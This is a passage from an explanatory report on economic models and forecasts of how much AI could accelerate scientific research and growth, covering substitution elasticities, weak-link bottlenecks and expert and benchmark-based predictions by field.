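| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 2, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. For example, a company that can advertise online or on posters will move online if online advertising becomes cheap. With an elasticity of 0.5, the scarce input limits output, because a thousand drug designs are a poor substitute for testing one of them. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, below which a shortage of one input puts a ceiling on output however abundant the other becomes.

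### Tasks within a research field

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applied this formula to research. The model's laboratory has a fixed budget, faces fixed prices, and can move money freely between tasks. Salaries make up about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, so Jones assigned the other third to machines, from computers to microscopes. The main examples use an elasticity of 0.5, roughly the value an earlier study found for the median field among hundreds in science and technology. However, that study looked at how output varied with the people on a team, not with their machines.

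| What becomes infinitely productive | Highest possible rise in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks machines already do | 2.25 times |
| Those, plus a quarter of the tasks people do now | 4 times |
| Those, plus nine tenths of the tasks people do now | 225 times |

AI can't speed up progress tenfold until it takes over about half of the tasks people now do, however good it is at the tasks it can do. Jones expects that superintelligent AI could greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, but might speed it up only modestly in drug development or particle physics. These are initial effects, and later gains will be smaller if discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones.

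A small acceleration would still matter a great deal over time. If annual productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, the 1.44-fold increase in the table's first row, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl reach a more hopeful formula. In a chapter that happens to share its title with the Google survey of scientists, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages and multiply them:

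scientific productivity = question generation × idea generation × design × testing

Doubling any one stage in the model doubles the total because the economists assume the team always has enough scientists to run every test it needs, so hypotheses never queue. The growing backlogs that scientists report suggest that many laboratories lack this spare capacity. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, the same economists, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), concluded that better hypotheses may bring little unless someone also invests heavily in testing.

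Unlike Amdahl's law, though, multiplication captures how better choices about what to test can reduce 1 − f, the share of work that AI seemed unable to speed up. If AI raises the share of candidate molecules that work from one in a hundred to one in ten, a laboratory needs only a tenth as many tests for each success. The gain stops when every candidate works. The 2026 model also assumes that some stages will still need human judgement, especially where data are sparse.

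### Fields within an economy

The same arithmetic applies to whole industries as to tasks. Suppose two industries are equally important, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. One becomes 100 times as productive and the other twice as productive. Total output rises to 3.9 times its original level, far below the simple average of 51. The fast industry's products become so cheap that its share of spending falls from 50 to 2 percent. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described in 1967 how slow-growing sectors take up a growing share of an economy.

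Benjamin Jones calls the combination a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each field, and then slow fields hold back the economy.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) introduced the model that most later work extends. The model assumes that every good or task is essential, that the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, and that a machine can fully replace a person at an automated task but can't help with the others. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can settle at a steady rate even as the automated share approaches 100 percent. Human labor remains the scarce input, and people still earn about two thirds of all income in the paper's simulation.

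In the model, growth accelerates only when machines leave no tasks for people. The growth rate keeps rising if machines perform every task in producing goods and technology keeps improving, and income becomes infinite within a finite time if they perform every task in research. This last result is the economic version of the self-improvement argument, and it fails if ideas become harder to find as research advances. Aghion and colleagues also describe physical limits that more intelligence cannot remove. Computers became about 10¹¹ times as fast between the Second World War and 2016, but the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient power plants can become.

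Charles Jones, one of the three, has since put numbers on these "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set the elasticity at 0.3 and calculated how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so infinitely good software would raise output by just under 1 percent. Infinite productivity at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth.

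Some evidence supports an elasticity as low as 0.3. Studies of how easily machines replace workers usually find values below 1, and the value for tasks should be lower still, because those studies also count the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. Computers' share of US business income also fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

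These results are for a fixed set of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulated what happens as that set grows, with new ideas improving machines and better machines producing more ideas.

| | Machines improve as in US business generally | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual productivity gain at a task, relative to people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
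| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The model breaks down at the last entry, so that figure is not a prediction of income. Both columns use the same elasticity, which makes the weak-link effect equally strong in each. The second economy pulls ahead because its machines improve faster and so take over more tasks sooner.

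Their history of automation supports the same point. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in US business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as they did. However, the estimates depend heavily on how the two economists measured automation. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

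Charles Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come late, because machines first have to take over the vast majority of weak links. For example, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

### Can a fast field pull slow ones along?

These models treat progress on the slow tasks as independent of progress on the fast ones, but advances in software and mathematics might also speed up the laboratory sciences. For example, Agrawal and colleagues point out that laboratory robots may depend on software as much as on hardware, so AI that is good at programming could help laboratories run more tests.

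The gain from AI shrinks at each step. If software is half the work of developing a laboratory robot, and AI does that half instantly, development goes twice as fast. Suppose this eventually produces robots that handle samples twice as fast as they otherwise would, and that handling takes up 30 percent of an experiment, with the rest spent waiting for cells to grow. The experiment then runs 1/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 1.18, times as fast. Infinitely fast robots would raise this to only 1.43. To go further, AI would have to shorten the wait or make it unnecessary.

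Aghion and colleagues sketch a more direct link, in which superintelligent AI works out how to improve physical technology:

yearly improvement in physical tasks = (cognitive ability)^γ × the contribution of capital and labour

If γ is 1, a thousandfold rise in cognitive ability makes physical technology improve a thousand times as fast, but if γ is 0.1, it improves only twice as fast. The economists give no value for γ. They also note that physical productivity might have a fixed maximum, in which case even a high γ would speed up progress only temporarily.

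Links between fields could also be strong enough to overcome bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which innovations in one area feed others, and growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. The model does not measure how large these spillovers are. To measure them, economists could compare the number of validated results from laboratories that adopted robots running AI-written software with the number from similar laboratories that did not.

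Computing is the best historical precedent, since no other field has improved so much for so long. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US economic growth stayed near 2 percent a year, which is fair evidence that rapid progress in one field doesn't automatically make the others improve as quickly. Computers may still have contributed a lot, since growth might have fallen well below 2 percent without them, as Jones and Tonetti's calculation for automation as a whole implies.

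### Ways around a bottleneck

When part of their work becomes easy, people can move to the tasks that remain, and the formulas show how much this is worth.

Suppose a laboratory has five designers and five testers, each person does one unit of work a month, and every result needs one unit of design and one of testing. The laboratory produces five results a month. If AI makes the designers ten times as fast, output stays at five because the testers can still test only five designs. If designers can retrain as testers, the best split is about 0.9 of a person on design and 9.1 on testing. Output then rises to 9.1 results a month, 1.8 times as many as before. Amdahl's law gives the same speedup, since it assumes that people move on to the next task as soon as they finish the last.

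Moving money has a similar effect in the economists' models. When AI becomes infinitely productive at a third of the work and the elasticity is 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula, which fixes all other inputs, gives a 1.5-fold gain. Benjamin Jones's gives 2.25, because the laboratory spends the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which then receive 1.5 times as much money. In general, if AI takes over a share *x* of spending,

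gain with inputs fixed = [1/(1 − x)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

gain when money moves = [1/(1 − x)]^(1/(1 − σ))

Reallocation can therefore raise the limit substantially, from 1.19 to 1.78 for cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3. But there is still a limit as long as the elasticity is below 1, and reaching 1.78 would require displaced office workers who become nurses or electricians to be as productive as the people already in those jobs.

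Money also speeds up some kinds of research more easily than others. A laboratory with twice as many incubators can run twice as many six-month experiments at once, so it will produce results twice as fast if the experiments are independent. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the extra incubators don't help.

Redesigning a process can shorten the work that AI doesn't speed up. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes a drug company, Capable, that shortened its timeline by building its own facility for animal studies, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman credits these changes, rather than AI, for the speed-up.

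That may understate AI's contribution, because the two kinds of change reinforce each other. Suppose a 12-month project consists of three months of analysis, three months of waiting for approvals and staff, and six months of biology. Making the analysis instant cuts the project to nine months, a speed-up of 1.33, and so does removing the waiting. Doing both leaves only the six months of biology and doubles the project's speed, which is more than the 1.78 from multiplying the separate gains. AI therefore makes reorganisation more worthwhile, since waiting takes up a larger share of a project once the analysis is quick.

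In principle, simulation is the most powerful reply because it replaces slow laboratory work with fast computing. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI does the other half instantly, the project runs twice as fast. If reliable simulations also replace half of the experiments, it runs four times as fast, and if they replace 80 percent, ten times as fast.

Making a simulation reliable is the hard part. Agrawal and colleagues describe how researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics questioned whether the materials it picked could bind carbon dioxide well enough. One of the researchers replied that the project was meant to try out more sophisticated techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively. If a simulation often picks bad candidates,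 the laboratory still has to test them, and the slow half of the project takes almost as long as before. Simulation works best where people already understand the underlying physics or have a lot of data, which is less often the case for whole organs and patients.

### Why the estimates differ so much

At the low end, Agrawal and colleagues quote Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that over ten years AI will raise US productivity by a total of at most 0.55 percent, and output by at most 0.9 percent. Acemoglu left out any transformation of science because he considered it unlikely within a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7 percent over the decade.

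Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that AI that can broadly replace human labour could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive, but they also thought that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. Erdil and Besiroglu both worked at Epoch AI, which later published *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects growth.

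Both sides allow for bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links, but *GATE* includes them too. It has a fixed parameter for how well automated and human tasks can substitute for each other, and it allows for inputs that can't keep growing. It leaves out some barriers to broad automation, such as rules that might reserve the work of lawyers or judges for people.

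The table uses Jones and Tonetti's formula to show how much output rises when AI becomes infinitely productive at a given share of the economy and other inputs stay fixed.

| Share of the economy | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 19% | 50% | 3.4 times the old output |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
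| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

With the elasticity at 0.3, widening automation from software to all cognitive work makes the gain more than 20 times as large. With all cognitive work automated, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the gain less than three times as large. The formula can give nearly any forecast in the debate, depending on which row the forecaster chooses.

Breadth probably explains most of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and the Epoch researchers', but the table doesn't show exactly how much. The estimates also cover different periods, and Acemoglu's leaves out faster research, which could later allow AI to automate more tasks. Even people who accept much of the weak-link argument disagree about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls much of what Charles Jones says sensible, but expects growth of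 at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because the author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

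## Forecasts of which fields will speed up

Economic models leave open how much of each field's work AI will take over. Forecasters have tried to estimate this by extending trends in test scores, asking panels of experts, and assessing a field's tasks one at a time. A few of their predictions can already be compared with what happened.

### Extending benchmark trends to 2030

*AI in 2030*, a September 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, starts its forecast from computing power. Developers had increased the computing used in the largest training runs four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI found no decisive obstacle to another thousandfold increase by 2030. Once models begin to improve at a task, more computing usually improves them further, so Epoch AI also extended the trends in benchmark scores.

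Epoch expected software and mathematics to gain most, because models can practise realistic tasks in those fields entirely on a computer. It expected desk-based research to flourish in other sciences too, while experiments lagged behind. For work without experiments, Epoch thought productivity would probably rise by at least 10 to 20 percent, based on trials with software engineers who used an AI assistant from late 2023.

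| Field | Prediction in September 2025 | Situation in December 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AI helps with proof sketches and formalisation, and might prove substantive results alone before 2030 | Models had settled famous open problems | Much too cautious |
| Software | AI solves benchmarks of well-defined repairs in 2026 and of hours-long research coding in 2027 | Models could rebuild some whole programs from scratch | About right, perhaps too cautious |
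| Molecular biology | Early-stage research grows, but laboratory work delays the benefits | Claude had found an enzyme system whose function nobody knew | Right so far |
| New drugs | Drugs that AI helped to develop are unlikely to reach the market by 2030 | Four years remain | Too early to judge |

The error in mathematics came from extrapolating past scores. Epoch had named proving a substantive new theorem as a task on which models were not yet improving much with scale. If successive versions of a model score 10, 20 and 30 percent on a test, a forecaster can reasonably expect about 40 next, but after three scores of 0, the next could be 0 or 60. Epoch therefore called its forecast a minimum. Most models scored zero in finance and law on GDPx, so those scores can't be used for extrapolation either.

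In software, testers soon needed harder tasks. Mantell and Stewart describe MirrorCode, a benchmark from June 2026 in which models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. By early July, the best model had scored 56 percent. Also in June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Disclosed vulnerabilities are concrete results, so they are better evidence of acceleration than hours saved. But some of the increase may have come from clearing a backlog of old flaws, which programmers can do only once.

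In biology, Epoch may be relying too heavily on computing power. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion. Parameters are only a rough guide to computing power, but this result suggests that the choice of data and design matters a great deal in genomics. Biologists may therefore have to wait for someone to do the specialised work of choosing them, however fast the largest models grow.

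Epoch also said that automating much of AI research could break its trends. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, a sign that this may have begun. Cotra adds that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. If the current pace continues and spreads to other companies, Epoch's dates for software and other digital work will probably be too late.

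### What expert panels expected

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's system did so in September 2026 by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down.

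A 60 percent forecast can still be right if the success comes early. If the chance was the same in each of the 15 years, it was about 6 percent a year, because 0.94¹⁵ is about 0.4, the probability that AI fails in all 15 years. Under that assumption, a success within the first year had about a 6 percent chance of happening. That it happened is fair evidence that the experts were too cautious about mathematics, though it is only one event.

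For a survey on AI in science, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It asked them about several fields, but in different terms:

| Field | What the experts had to forecast |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem |
| Physics, materials science, medicine | The percentage of 2030 publications that are "AI-engaged" |
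| Drug discovery | The share of recently approved drugs' US sales that comes from AI-discovered drugs |

The answers can't show which fields AI speeds up most. A materials scientist can use AI in every paper without producing useful materials any faster. Drug sales are closer to what patients care about, but they could stay low for years after AI had transformed how researchers choose drug candidates. According to Stanford HAI, publications on AI made up between 5.8 and 8.8 percent of research output in 2025, depending on the field. That range is narrow compared with the difference between AI's effects on mathematics and on medicine.

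Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. When the median forecast is 60 percent, one expert may therefore consider success nearly certain while another considers it unlikely.

These panels have only a short record. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 forecasts from an earlier tournament on long-term risks whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did equally well, and much better than educated members of the public, but they underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Almost no one has a record of predicting which fields AI will speed up first, so forecasters who know they have underestimated AI in general still don't know whether to raise their estimates more for chemistry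 or for law.

The wording of a question can also mislead. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its report after critics found an error in how it had framed one question. The question asked for a "metaprediction", a forecast of how other people will judge an outcome. This can differ from a person's own forecast, since someone could expect rapid progress and still predict that most of the panel will call it moderate.

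The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how panellists updated their 2025 forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. For this report, repeating the questions about mathematics and drugs would be more useful, because it would show whether AI's success in mathematics changed anyone's expectations for medicine.

### Two forecasts for biology

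In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, which would be 5 to 20 times as fast. Those five to ten years start when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to run as millions of copies. Models that still show poor judgement about their own research don't fit that description, so the period hasn't started yet.

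Asimov Press quotes Amodei as saying that the main obstacles to faster progress in biology are data, the speed of the physical world and biology's intrinsic complexity. He still expected a large speed-up, because a few discoveries, such as cheap DNA sequencing and CRISPR, make much of later research easier, and a huge number of capable AI researchers could make such discoveries more often. Asimov Press replies that biologists would first have to run experiments much faster and collect better data. Its essay covers only research on cells, and later tests on animals and patients would add further delays.

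*To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* (TsviBT, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong in late November, starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that AI progress tapers off because of regulation or a technical plateau. This leaves "current-shape AI", which has roughly today's mix of strengths and weaknesses. It can become faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable, and developers can add ordinary kinds of training, such as robotics simulations, but not significantly new methods that would change the mix.

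TsviBT then separates the tasks that such AI would speed up tenfold, a hundredfold or more from those it would speed up only a little, such as conceptual understanding and designing novel experiments. The effect on biology depends on how much time each kind of task takes. The hypothetical figures below are for a laboratory project that takes 100 weeks without AI.

| Task | Weeks without AI | Assumed speed-up | Weeks with AI |
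|---|---|---|---|
| Searching papers and sequence databases | 10 | 100 times | 0.1 |
| Writing software and analysing data | 20 | 10 times | 2 |
| Designing novel experiments and interpreting results | 20 | 1.5 times | 13.3 |
| Handling cells and animals | 20 | None | 20 |
| Waiting for cells and animals to grow | 30 | None | 30 |
| Whole project | 100 | 1.5 times | 65.4 |

The second row may be generous, since scientists in OpenAI's survey put their own speed-up in coding at 2.83 times. Using that figure lowers the project's overall speed-up only from 1.5 to 1.4. A change in what AI can do elsewhere matters more:

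- If AI also designed and interpreted experiments ten times as fast, the project would run 1.8 times as fast.
- If, instead, robots handled the cells and animals four times as fast, it would run twice as fast.
- If AI designed experiments ten times as fast and chose them so well that the laboratory needed only half as many, the project would run 3.4 times as fast.

A tenfold speed-up, the middle of Amodei's range, would leave ten weeks for all the work. Even if AI made all the desk work at least ten times as fast, the laboratory would have to cut its experiments from 50 weeks to about six. Amodei's forecast therefore requires AI to make most experiments unnecessary or invent much quicker ones. Both depend most on conceptual understanding, the area where TsviBT expects today's kind of AI to help least.

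*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of experiments needed. An AI system would keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it and review its hypotheses as results came in, while scientists chose which experiments to pursue. The system would have to learn from feedback that is rare, late and unreliable. Laboratories have confirmed biomedical findings from several AI systems, but Zitnik calls the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

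The enzyme Claude found fits TsviBT's division well, since the search was quick but the enzyme's function is still unknown. But AI progress shows no sign of the plateau that TsviBT assumes, so the essay is more useful as a low estimate of what biology would gain from existing abilities than as a prediction of the next decade.

### How hard is the technology to build?

Some forecasts go well beyond faster biology. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho examine the claim that spacecraft travelling near the speed of light, or machines that build things molecule by molecule, will follow within a few years of automated AI research. They divide the argument into two steps:

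1. Once AI does all AI research, AI systems quickly become far better than human experts.
2. Enough such systems can develop almost any technology within a few years.

Denain and Ho find the first step quite plausible but object that forecasters have hardly examined the second, which depends on the technology as well as the AI. For example, a nuclear weapon is harder to build than an axe, whoever builds it. Denain and Ho propose choosing a specific technology and defining it precisely, stating assumptions about the AI (how many workers there are, how fast they work, and what machines they have), and then estimating the time and resources required.

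Spaceflight offers a precedent. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how much speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here *v* is the speed of the exhaust, *m₀* the rocket's mass at launch and *m₁* its mass once the fuel is gone. Escaping the Earth requires a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second, if we ignore air resistance and the pull of gravity during the ascent. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so a rocket needs about 12 kilograms at launch for each kilogram that escapes. With an exhaust speed of 2 kilometres per second, a high estimate for gunpowder, it needs about 270. Tsiolkovsky could therefore show that liquid fuel was the promising route, 41 years before a rocket first reached space.

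Denain and Ho acknowledge that they picked successful examples and that including failures might make this kind of forecasting look worse. They also answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AI systems with the skills of top human experts could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Smarter systems might also succeed where expert-level ones fail, but a negative result would at least show which extra ability matters.

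The method suits some fields better than others. Tsiolkovsky could rely on Newton's mechanics, but no comparable equation predicts how a patient with schizophrenia will respond to a drug. A forecaster can still calculate the delays that are already known. Suppose a trial of a drug to prevent dementia takes two years to recruit patients and then follows them for five. Even if AI finds the drug in a day, showing that it works will take at least seven years. Anyone who disputes that estimate has to explain how to shorten the trial, which is more useful than arguing about how clever AI will be.

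### Where the revenue will be

Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors where the most capable models bring high returns, rather than from the economy as a whole. For that reason, they left government, real estate and insurance out of GDPx. They think it would be a mistake for a benchmark to weight occupations by their share of the economy.

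Even if most AI revenue came from a few sectors, that would not prove that AI is narrow. A model might be equally good at designing chips and handling insurance claims, but a small improvement in a chip could be worth millions, while a slightly better claims letter is worth almost nothing. Concentrated revenue could still make models' abilities more uneven later, because developers have more reason to buy training tasks for sectors that pay. GDPx can't test SemiAnalysis's forecast because it doesn't measure the sectors that SemiAnalysis expects to matter less.

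### What the forecasts assume about transfer

All of these forecasts depend on how much training in one domain improves performance in others, but the forecasters seldom state what they assume about this. The table lists an assumption inferred from each forecast's reasoning.

| Forecast | Implied assumption about transfer | How the forecast changes if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *AI in 2030* | General models keep improving at desk work in every field, but some scientific tasks need their own data | With less transfer, desk-based gains stay mostly in software and mathematics. With more, fields where models now score zero could improve suddenly |
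| Amodei | Powerful AI is excellent in nearly every relevant field, so no important gap remains in biology | Biology waits for its own data and training, and the five to ten years start later |
| TsviBT | Strength at searching and coding carries over only weakly to conceptual work | Conceptual work speeds up too. The project above runs 1.8 to 3.4 times as fast instead of 1.5 |
| SemiAnalysis | Sectors differ enough that developers should concentrate on the most valuable ones | Neglected sectors improve without their own training, and revenue may spread more widely |
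| Denain and Ho | None, because the forecaster states the AI's abilities at the start | The forecaster repeats the estimate with weaker AI in the relevant field |
| Expert panel | None stated, since experts answer separately for each field | With strong transfer, success in mathematics should raise the forecasts for drug discovery |

The mathematical results of 2026 can't show which assumption is right, because developers had trained models heavily on mathematics. Someone who now expects faster progress in biology because of these results needs a further reason to think that the skill carries over. Researchers could ask experts to forecast progress in drug discovery twice, first if AI keeps improving at mathematics and then if it stops. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much the experts expect the skill to carry over.
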